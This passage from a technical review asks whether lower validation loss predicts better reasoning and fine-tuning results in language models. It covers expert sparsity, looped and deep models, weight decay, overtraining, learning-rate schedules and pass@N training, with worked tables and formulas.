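They found the same pattern in programming. They trained new models on 95 billion tokens of Python code, seen over four passes, and 30 billion tokens of web text. Among models with many active parameters, extra sparsity reduced the share of programs that passed their tests on the first try. This evidence is weaker because one of the two benchmarks, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a score of 20% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The validation loss of the largest coding models also did not fully stabilize,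 so it is less clear that their loss was still improving.

### Why extra experts might hurt

Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may need a lot of computation per token, which extra experts don't provide. It may also need a lot of training per parameter, and adding experts divides the same text among more of them. If each token goes to two experts (k = 2) and the split is even, each of 8 experts trains on about 31 billion tokens, while each of 128 experts trains on about 2 billion. Extra experts still give the model more room to store facts, even if each one trains on fewer tokens.

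Among models with the same total number of parameters, those that activated more experts per token did better at mathematics, which supports the first explanation. Activating more parameters also lowered the loss, so loss would have been a good guide to that choice. Loss is misleading when a developer has to choose between more experts in total and more experts per token.

For the second explanation, Nakamura and colleagues divided the number of training tokens by the total number of parameters. Accuracy on mathematics peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter and was lower on either side, while factual recall kept improving as the ratio fell. Models with 32 layers showed the same pattern.

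With 125 billion tokens, 20 tokens per parameter means a model of about 6.25 billion parameters. Each expert contains three matrices of d × 2d numbers in every layer, where d is the width, so we can work out how many experts that allows:

| Width d | Parameters per expert, over 16 layers | Parameters outside the experts | Experts at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 million | 0.12 billion | about 240 |
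| 1,024 | 101 million | 0.27 billion | about 60 |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 0.68 billion | about 14 |

On this account, the narrowest models should benefit from almost every expert added, and the widest should get worse with more than about 14. This fits another finding by Nakamura and colleagues, that among models with the same number of active parameters, sparser ones were better at mathematics when that number was small and denser ones were better when it was large.

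But the main experiments can't show that the peak depends on the ratio rather than on model size. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a peak at 20 tokens per parameter is also a peak at 6.25 billion parameters. Separating the two would require repeating the comparison with a different number of tokens.

Nakamura and colleagues did train one design for longer, with a width of 2,048, 16 experts and k = 2:

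| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Factual recall nearly doubled, while GSM8K improved by only 4.5 percentage points. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the small gain on GSM8K to a shortage of good mathematical text, since most of the additional tokens came from the web. Mathematics made up about 26% of the smaller collection and about 7% of the larger one, so the amount of mathematics roughly doubled while the total rose eightfold. The experiment provides little evidence about the best number of experts, because they tested only one number. They acknowledge that with more data, sparser models might become optimal, even for reasoning.

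The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may also have contributed. All the main models used the same peak rate, and Nakamura and colleagues tried other rates only in models with 16 experts and k = 2, so they can't rule out that a different rate would have suited the largest models better. These trials did show that design isn't the only influence on reasoning, because among models with the same training loss, those with lower learning rates and smaller initial weights did better at mathematics. Other researchers attribute some differences of this kind to flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters change.

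### Voting and reinforcement learning

Neither extra sampling nor later training repaired the weakness of the base models with the most experts. Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. They also trained the models with RL, sampling five answers to each problem and reinforcing those that scored better than the others. Both methods raised scores, but the models with the most experts still did worse than those with somewhat fewer. RL on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

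Two results make this finding less general. As the number of samples grew, the decline shrank in models with k = 8 but became steeper in models with k = 2. RL also somewhat changed the relationship between sparsity and accuracy when the base models had not seen problems like those in GSM8K. Nakamura and colleagues leave this effect for future work.

They also took a model with 128 experts, trained with k = 2, and activated more experts when it answered questions. Doubling k sometimes improved the accuracy of a single answer, but the original setting was best when the final answer was chosen by voting among several. Extra computation of this kind seems to help only if the model has trained with it.

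### A plateau or a decline?

*Mixture of Parrots*, an earlier study by Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2025), also kept the number of active parameters fixed while adding experts. According to Yokota's summary, accuracy on memorisation tasks rose with the total number of parameters, while accuracy on reasoning tasks did not. Jelassi and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the difference.

If reasoning plateaus as loss falls, the lower loss has failed to predict better reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning declined, so a developer would have done better to choose a model with a higher loss. The plateau has more support, since both groups found that extra experts help memory more than reasoning. The evidence for a decline comes mainly from Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, and the result may depend on their use of 125 billion tokens.

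Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for activating more experts. They tested models on new combinations of familiar skills, including symbolic puzzles, and dispute the assumption that activating very few experts is enough. However, Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, report that mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, even when parameters, computation and data are all equal. The problem is therefore more likely to be having too many experts for the available computation and data than using experts at all.

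### Running the same layers again

A looped model adds computation without adding parameters by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block. A 12-layer block run twice does as much computation as 24 separate layers but has the parameters of only 12.

Some problems need many steps but little stored knowledge. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A model with a single layer, run once, got essentially none of the 32-number sums right. With the layer run 12 times, it got 99.6% right, while a model with 12 separate layers got 100%. On artificial algebra problems, a single layer scored 24.5% when run once and 73.2% when run eight times, the same score as a model with eight separate layers.

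They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. All the models in the table do as much computation as 24 layers, except the one marked as run once:

| Model | Perplexity | Fact recall | Questions about a given text | Mathematics | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
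| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 8 layers, run three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 layers, run four times | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The most favourable result for looping came from the 12-layer model run twice. It scored five points higher in mathematics than the 24-layer model, although its loss on the same validation text was 0.065 nats higher. Only one other looped model beat the 24-layer model at mathematics, by half a point. Part of the five-point gap could be noise, because the mathematics scores are uneven. The six-layer model run four times did better than the eight-layer model run three times, despite having fewer parameters.

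The results for simple reasoning are more consistent, since all five looped models beat the 24-layer one. These tests are short chains of assignments, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where the answer is 2. The four-layer model had the highest perplexity of the looped models and the best score.

Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at equal loss, using checkpoints saved during training. The two kinds of model scored about the same on fact recall, but the looped models scored higher on mathematics and on questions about a given text. Comparing the models by loss alone would therefore underestimate the looped models' reasoning.

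### Where looped models and loss agree

A later study, *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026), found no such reversal. It compared an ordinary 24-layer model with several versions of a three-layer block run eight times. The 24-layer model had a perplexity of 9.49 and a mean accuracy of 45.3% on ten language tasks. The plain looped model had a perplexity of 10.91 and an accuracy of 42.9%. The LoopFormer model, which gives each pass a measure of how far through the sequence it is, reached 10.28 and 44.8%.

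Across the seven models that did this much computation, the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy is about −0.9, so loss predicted accuracy well. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because none of the ten tasks was mathematics, and many of them tested common sense or general knowledge. Ciccone and colleagues also trained on only 25 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Saunshi and colleagues. Their results show that a looped model's higher loss can reflect a real disadvantage on ordinary language tasks.

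It isn't clear why looping helps reasoning. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained a single attention layer on an artificial language and compared it with the same layer applied three times in a loop. Both models quickly learned the easy sequences. The ordinary model then stopped improving on the hard ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 44.7% to 54.7%. They conjecture that looping changes the shape of the loss surface and so keeps training from getting stuck.

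But their looped model did three times as much computation as the ordinary one. The experiment may help explain why extra passes lower the loss. It doesn't explain how a looped model could beat a deeper model that does the same amount of computation and has a lower loss.

### Deep models and wide models

Developers can also change the number of steps without sharing any layers by making a model deeper and narrower. The number of parameters grows with the number of layers and with the square of the width, so a model with four times as many layers has to be half as wide to keep the same number of parameters.

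Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters each on 250 billion tokens. The deep model had 512 layers and a width of 1,024, and the wide model had 128 layers and a width of 2,048, counting attention and feed-forward parts as separate layers. The wide model had the lower training loss, but their average scores were almost identical (52.3 for the deep model and 52.2 for the wide one). The deep model did better on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

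Chen and Wei conclude that training loss doesn't necessarily track performance on tasks, especially in very deep models. However, they trained the deep model at twice the peak learning rate of the wide one. At the lower rate, the deep model scored 31.1 instead of 38.1 on GSM8K and 48.1 instead of 52.9 on MMLU, and its average was 49.4, below the wide model's. Each shape may need its own learning rate, but the deep model's advantage on reasoning could come from the higher rate as well as from the depth.

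The paper's main proposal, KEEL, changes how each layer's output combines with its input so that very deep models train more reliably. Loss and performance agreed in a test with 256 layers and 40 billion tokens of public web text. KEEL had a lower final training loss than the standard design and a higher average score, 68.2 against 66.7. Early in the shorter 10-billion-token run, KEEL's loss was higher, so a developer who compared the two designs at that point would have picked the wrong one.

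### Parameters and computation lower loss at different rates

Extra parameters help a model store facts, and extra computation helps it work through several steps. Both lower the loss, but the same reduction can bring very different gains in ability depending on which one produced it. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, running the layers of a 12-layer model twice instead of once lowered its loss by 0.032 nats and raised its mathematics score from 26.7 to 34.3. Replacing the second run with 12 new layers lowered the loss by another 0.065 nats and raised the fact recall score from 9.3 to 11.2, but the mathematics score fell to 29.3.

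They made the same comparison at four sizes, calculating how much of the gap between a small model and the 24-layer model was closed by looping alone:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{looped} - \text{small}}{\text{24-layer} - \text{small}}$$

At 0%, looping has no effect, and at 100% the looped model matches the 24-layer one:

| Looped model | Perplexity | Fact recall | Questions about a given text | Mathematics | Simple reasoning |
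|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run twice | 34% | 37% | 56% | 282% | 131% |
| 8 layers, run three times | 41% | 44% | 72% | 92% | 153% |
| 6 layers, run four times | 44% | 58% | 64% | 104% | 136% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 48% | 52% | 61% | 77% | 133% |

The figures for fact recall are close to those for perplexity, but the figures for mathematics and simple reasoning are far higher. The 282% figure is exaggerated because the 12-layer and 24-layer models were only 2.6 points apart in mathematics, but the difference between fact recall and reasoning holds at every size.

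This helps explain why extra experts can lower the loss without improving reasoning, but not why they would make reasoning worse. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to too little training per parameter. That can't easily account for the looped models' advantage, because the 24-layer model had about 250 training tokens per parameter, far more than 20. Saunshi and colleagues say that looping gives models a bias towards reasoning and that the reason is still an open question.

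A model can reason better without having a higher loss. Saunshi and colleagues trained five versions of a 24-layer model with an extra term in the training objective that made the weights of successive blocks of layers more similar. The best version had a perplexity of 7.38, almost the same as the ordinary model's 7.40, but scored 36.4 in mathematics instead of 29.3 and 12.5 in fact recall instead of 11.2. All five versions beat the ordinary model at mathematics and four beat it at simple reasoning, but a developer comparing only validation loss would have had almost no reason to prefer any of them.

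## Base models with lower loss that are harder to train further

Developers fine-tune most base models before anyone uses them, and often follow this with RL, so a base model's validation loss is measured before training is finished. Several groups have found base models with lower loss that were worse after fine-tuning, but a large experiment on chess puzzles found that models with lower loss were still better after both fine-tuning and RL. These studies did not all measure the same thing. A base model may be worse after fine-tuning because it learns the new task less well, or because it learns the task but forgets more of what it already knew.

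### Raising the weight decay

In AdamW, a widely used training method, weight decay shrinks each parameter slightly at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma\lambda\theta_t$$

where θ′ is the parameter after the usual adjustment to lower the loss, γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a parameter by about 4% over 1,000 steps if nothing else changed it. A weight decay of 1.0 would shrink it by about 33%.

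The usual setting is 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares other values in five groups of models, which use designs from Meta (Llama-2) and the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo-2). The last column shows which value gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning:

| Models | Tokens per parameter | Values tried | Lowest validation loss | Best after fine-tuning |
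|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 10, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 10, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 11, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The value with the lowest validation loss was also the best for fine-tuning only in the 4-billion-parameter models, where the researchers tried just three values. In the other four groups, the best value for fine-tuning was the next one up among those they fine-tuned, so choosing by loss gave a value that was close but slightly too low.

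The last group shows the clearest reversal. Validation loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. Before fine-tuning, the three models averaged 61%, 60% and 56% respectively on five tests of language understanding and common sense, so the model with the highest loss was also the weakest. After fine-tuning, both models with higher loss did better on the reasoning tasks than the model with the lowest loss.

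The model with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, so it may differ from the others in more than weight decay. The broader finding, that higher weight decay in pretraining gives better results after fine-tuning, looks more reliable. It held when the researchers fine-tuned four of the OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per parameter, in 216 runs that varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the fine-tuning.

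The researchers offer several possible reasons. With higher weight decay, linear probes predicted the topic and sentiment of a text from the model's activations more accurately, and the gap between training and validation loss was smaller. They acknowledge that both findings are correlations.

### Training for too long

More training data can also lower the loss but leave a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on conversations from Anthropic, however, the 3-trillion-token model did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token model, and about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one. It was also up to 3% worse at following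 instructions.

The models lost existing skills more often than they failed to learn new ones. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, but scores on a test of physical common sense fell.

They call this pattern catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. However, that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model was at its best at 2,300. If the pattern depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the same point. That amount is not unusual, since Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

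### Why longer training might make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues propose that as pretraining continues, the same change to a model's parameters does more damage. They tested this with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. With enough noise, the models pretrained longest had higher perplexity than models trained on less text.

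Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for the damage. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by Δ, the loss on the original data rises by

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss climbs in the direction of the change. Doubling the change quadruples the damage. Suppose that curvature doubles each time a developer extends pretraining:

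| Pretraining | Base loss | Loss after a small change | Loss after a change twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.04 |
| Medium | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| Long | 2.85 | 2.89 | 3.01 |

In these invented figures, the model with the longest pretraining is the best base model and remains the best after fine-tuning changes its parameters slightly. After the larger change, it falls behind the model with medium pretraining. Whether a developer sees overtraining therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moves the parameters.

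Springer and colleagues also give a reason why curvature might grow. They analyse a simple two-layer network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

Here d is the size of the network, and γ, which earlier stood for the learning rate, is the size of the noise. The second term is how much learning the feature lowers the loss without noise, and the first is how much the loss rises because noise disturbs the feature. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, compared with 25 without noise. A feature of strength 1 raises the loss by 1, although it would lower it by 1 without noise. Only weak features remain to be learned late in training, so each one adds more loss through noise than it removes. The analysis shows that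 the effect can arise, but not that this is why it arises in language models, which are far more complicated.

Fine-tuning gave more mixed results than adding noise did. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, perplexity on general text got worse for four of the tasks, including mathematics and code. Perplexity on the task itself got worse for only two, both classification tasks. In these experiments, the harm also showed up in the loss when it was measured again after fine-tuning.

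### Equal loss and flatness

Models with the same loss can also have different curvature. The claim that models with equal pretraining loss can have different abilities comes mainly from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They found three ways to change the downstream performance of models near that minimum while the loss stayed almost the same.

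One was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling, which improved accuracy on later tasks. Another was to use a larger model, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. The third was to add a training objective designed to spoil the model for later tasks. The table shows this for a 235-million-parameter model and a language with a randomly generated grammar. The two tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories, using a linear probe:

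| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table represents each sentence by the exact probabilities of the missing words, without any training. Its loss is therefore the lowest possible, but it did worst on both tasks. Predicting the words perfectly did not require a representation from which a probe could easily read the grammar.

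Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvature over all the parameters. A lower trace means a flatter solution. Adding random noise of variance s² to every parameter raises the loss, on average, by about s²/2 times the trace. The ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and reached 55.7% accuracy on a third task, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and reached 50.2%. Among models of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

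They also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that training moves the model towards flatter solutions after the loss reaches its minimum. Each batch still changes the parameters slightly at random, and these changes gradually move the model away from steep areas. This would explain why extra training helped in their experiments.

Springer and colleagues found the opposite, that models became more fragile with extra training. Both results can be right, because Liu and colleagues' models had almost nothing left to learn about their artificial languages, while models trained on web text rarely reach that point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such near-perfect models cannot yet be achieved on real data, so their experiments are better evidence that models with equal loss can differ than that they often do in practice.

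### Keeping the learning rate high

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss but may leave the model in a steeper area. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the usual schedules with one that keeps the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Some of their models also had a mid-training stage, a further round of training on selected high-quality data before fine-tuning. The table shows how the constant rate compared with the best of the usual schedules on each measure:

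| Model and training | Validation loss | Benchmark score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

This is good evidence that lower loss can go with a worse final model. The losses in each comparison were measured on the same data, and Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for every base model. The gains after fine-tuning are small, and one of 0.3 points could easily be noise, but all six go the same way. The loss gaps are substantial. The constant learning rate raised the 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.127 nats, while Qin and colleagues' scaling law predicts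 that doubling the training data of a 600-million-parameter model would lower its loss by 0.18 nats.

Among schedules that followed the usual approach of lowering the learning rate at some point, validation loss was still a good predictor of the score after fine-tuning. Across the seven such schedules with mid-training, the rank correlation between the two works out at about −0.95 for the smaller model and −0.7 for the larger one. A developer comparing only those seven would have had good reason to trust loss, but would have missed the best option. In the runs of 2 trillion tokens, however, loss was a poor predictor of how even the usual schedules ranked after fine-tuning.

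Yano and colleagues found that models trained with the usual learning-rate schedules had two to three times as much curvature as those trained at a constant rate. Across their 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between curvature and score after fine-tuning was −0.71. This is consistent with the idea that flatter models fine-tune better, but it is based on only a handful of models.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, causes overtraining. They tracked how much the predictions of several public models changed under random noise during pretraining. In two models that kept a constant learning rate for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed level at first, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting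 after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They say this evidence is correlational and can't establish the cause.

Their account could explain the OLMo-1B result, because those checkpoints came from a single run and the later ones had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues noticed this problem, so they decayed the learning rate to zero in all their small models. Longer pretraining still made these models more fragile. But a longer run on such a schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of low learning rates.

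### Making models less fragile

Watts and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original overtraining paper, found the same growing fragility in models of 20 to 150 million parameters. They then tried three ways of making the solution flatter. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, even when they were high enough to raise the base model's loss. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting at a given level of performance on the new task, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest base loss.

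The third way was sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model to keep its loss low even after a small harmful change to its parameters:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, the method moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The resulting base models had a loss similar to or higher than that of ordinary ones. But when Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models of both kinds on code until they reached the same loss on code, the loss on general text rose by about 0.1 for the models trained with this method, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary ones.

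Sharpness-aware training also helped when used only at the end of training. An OLMo-2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens was trained this way on another 50 billion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a model trained with the standard recipe for those last 50 billion tokens.

A developer can also reduce the damage without changing the base model. Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates in fine-tuning caused less forgetting, even when they compared models with the same fine-tuning loss. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and replaced the sudden switch to fine-tuning with a gradual one:

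$$J_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{pretraining}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the model begins with its old objective and ends with only the new one. This gradual change reduced the harm from long pretraining, so part of what looks like a flaw in the base model comes from how developers fine-tune it.

### Chess puzzles where the lower loss stayed ahead

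Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to solve puzzles. The fine-tuning examples listed several possible sequences of moves, followed by the solution. During RL, a model earned a reward only if every move in its answer was correct.

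Among models of the same size, checkpoints that were stronger before fine-tuning were also stronger after it. Shen and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at a fixed amount of pretraining computation. The size with the lowest validation loss on human games was close to the size that solved the most puzzles, whether they counted one attempt per puzzle or 16.

Loss was an even better guide after RL. Shen and colleagues fitted each model's pass@1, R, with

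$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation spent on RL. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. The rank correlation between loss and the first term was −0.93 at the smallest reference amount and −0.99 at the largest. For runs that stopped short of the reference amount, the score is an extrapolation, which may make the relationship look tidier than it is.

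Longer pretraining also helped models learn faster from RL. The correlation between g and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. The later checkpoints gained more from further training, whereas they should have gained less if long pretraining had made these models fragile.

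### What could reconcile the results

Shen and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data, which both change loss and ability a great deal, and kept the training recipe the same. The studies of weight decay and learning rates instead varied the recipe and kept size and data fixed. Loss may rank small and large models correctly and still be lower for the worse recipe. Similarly, it ranked Yano and colleagues' usual schedules well but put the constant rate last at both sizes in the standard mid-training runs.

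The amount of pretraining may matter too. Shen and colleagues' mathematics model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B kept improving until about 2,300. This explains the chess results less well, because the longest chess runs used 52 billion tokens, which would be 2,600 per parameter for a model with 20 million parameters.

A better explanation for chess is that the new task was close to the old one. The puzzle models used the same move notation throughout, and Shen and colleagues built the fine-tuning examples from a pretrained model's continuations, so fine-tuning probably didn't have to change the parameters much. In Springer and colleagues' analysis, long pretraining does harm when the new task differs enough from the old one. Watts and colleagues likewise saw the smallest benefit from flatter models on Tülu 3, the fine-tuning set they thought was most like their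 pretraining text.

The learning rate could explain some of the disagreement in mathematics. Shen and colleagues lowered it separately before saving each checkpoint, whereas OLMo-1B's checkpoints were saved at successive points in a single decline. If a falling learning rate causes most of the fragility, it would have affected all 14 of Shen and colleagues' checkpoints to a similar degree, and the ones with lower loss would stay ahead after further training.

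Finally, Shen and colleagues tested whether their models had learned the new task, but the clearest harm in the overtraining experiments was to old abilities. A chess model could become excellent at puzzles and much worse at predicting human games, and its puzzle score would not show the decline. Measuring the loss on human games again after RL would show whether this had happened, and it takes little compute.

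## Fine-tuning: lower loss and fewer solved problems

Too much fine-tuning can harm even a sound base model. When a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, a developer can sample many answers and keep a correct one. Longer fine-tuning can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but reduce the share of problems it solves when given hundreds of attempts. It can also make the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Validation loss often rises when this happens, so the developer can spot the problem, but in one experiment it kept falling.

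### One attempt and many attempts

If a model gives the correct answer to problem i a probability pᵢ, then at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N. Over M problems,

$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

With a single problem, a higher p always means a lower loss and a higher pass@N. With several problems, the two can disagree. Suppose that model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 80% of problems and 0.0001 on the rest, while model B gives it 0.14 on every problem:

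| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on the right answer (nats) | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| pass@1 | 72% | 14% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 70% |
| pass@32 | 80% | 99% |

Model A has a slightly lower loss and is five times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but with 11 or more attempts model B solves more problems. Extra attempts hardly help A, because it has almost no chance on the problems it doesn't already solve. More generally, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that for a given pass@1, a model solves the most problems in N attempts when it is equally likely to succeed on all of them.

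### More training, fewer solved problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found this trade-off in a real model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, training it to give the answer without any working, and tested it on 500 others. An epoch is one pass over the training data:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
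|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model's pass@16 fell from 30% after the first epoch to 23% after the fourth. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, its pass@16 would have risen from 51% to 71%. Its successes were therefore increasingly concentrated on a few problems.

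Chen, Raventós and colleagues blame overconfidence. They had the model answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and recorded the probability it gave to that answer. This probability rose throughout training, but only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 will mostly repeat it, however many times a developer samples. Easy problems contributed to the overconfidence, and near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest ones had begun to harm performance at 256 attempts.

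Their main results compare pass@1 with pass@N. A developer who watched only pass@1 would have kept training, but validation loss would probably have revealed the problem. After the first epoch, the model failed to solve 17.5% of the test problems in 4,000 attempts at each, and after the fourth, 37%. When a correct answer doesn't appear in 4,000 attempts, the model probably gives it less than a 1 in 4,000 chance, which means a loss of more than 8 nats. The number of such problems about doubled, so the average loss on correct answers almost certainly rose.

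The decline may also matter less in practice than it appears to from the table. Many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers, so a model that spreads its guesses widely will sometimes be right by luck. When Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions, the decline almost disappeared. The model's pass@64 was 51.2% after one epoch, 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five, and the drop between three and five epochs is small enough to be noise.

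### A loss function for many attempts

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose training directly for success in N attempts. Their loss for one problem is

$$\ell_N = -\ln\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

With N = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With N = 32, the mean loss in the invented example is 1.15 for model A and 0.008 for model B, so the new loss is much lower for the model that solves more problems in 32 attempts.

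The new loss limits overconfidence by shrinking the gradient on problems that the model can already solve in N attempts. Compared with ordinary training, it multiplies the gradient by

$$F = \frac{N(1-p)^{N-1}p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For N = 256, the gradient is 88% of its usual size when p is 0.1%, 21% when p is 1%, and almost zero when p is 5%. The model therefore stops learning from a problem while p is still low.

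Models trained this way did best when the N used in training was close to the number of attempts in the test. With worked solutions and N = 64, the new loss raised pass@64 after five epochs from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

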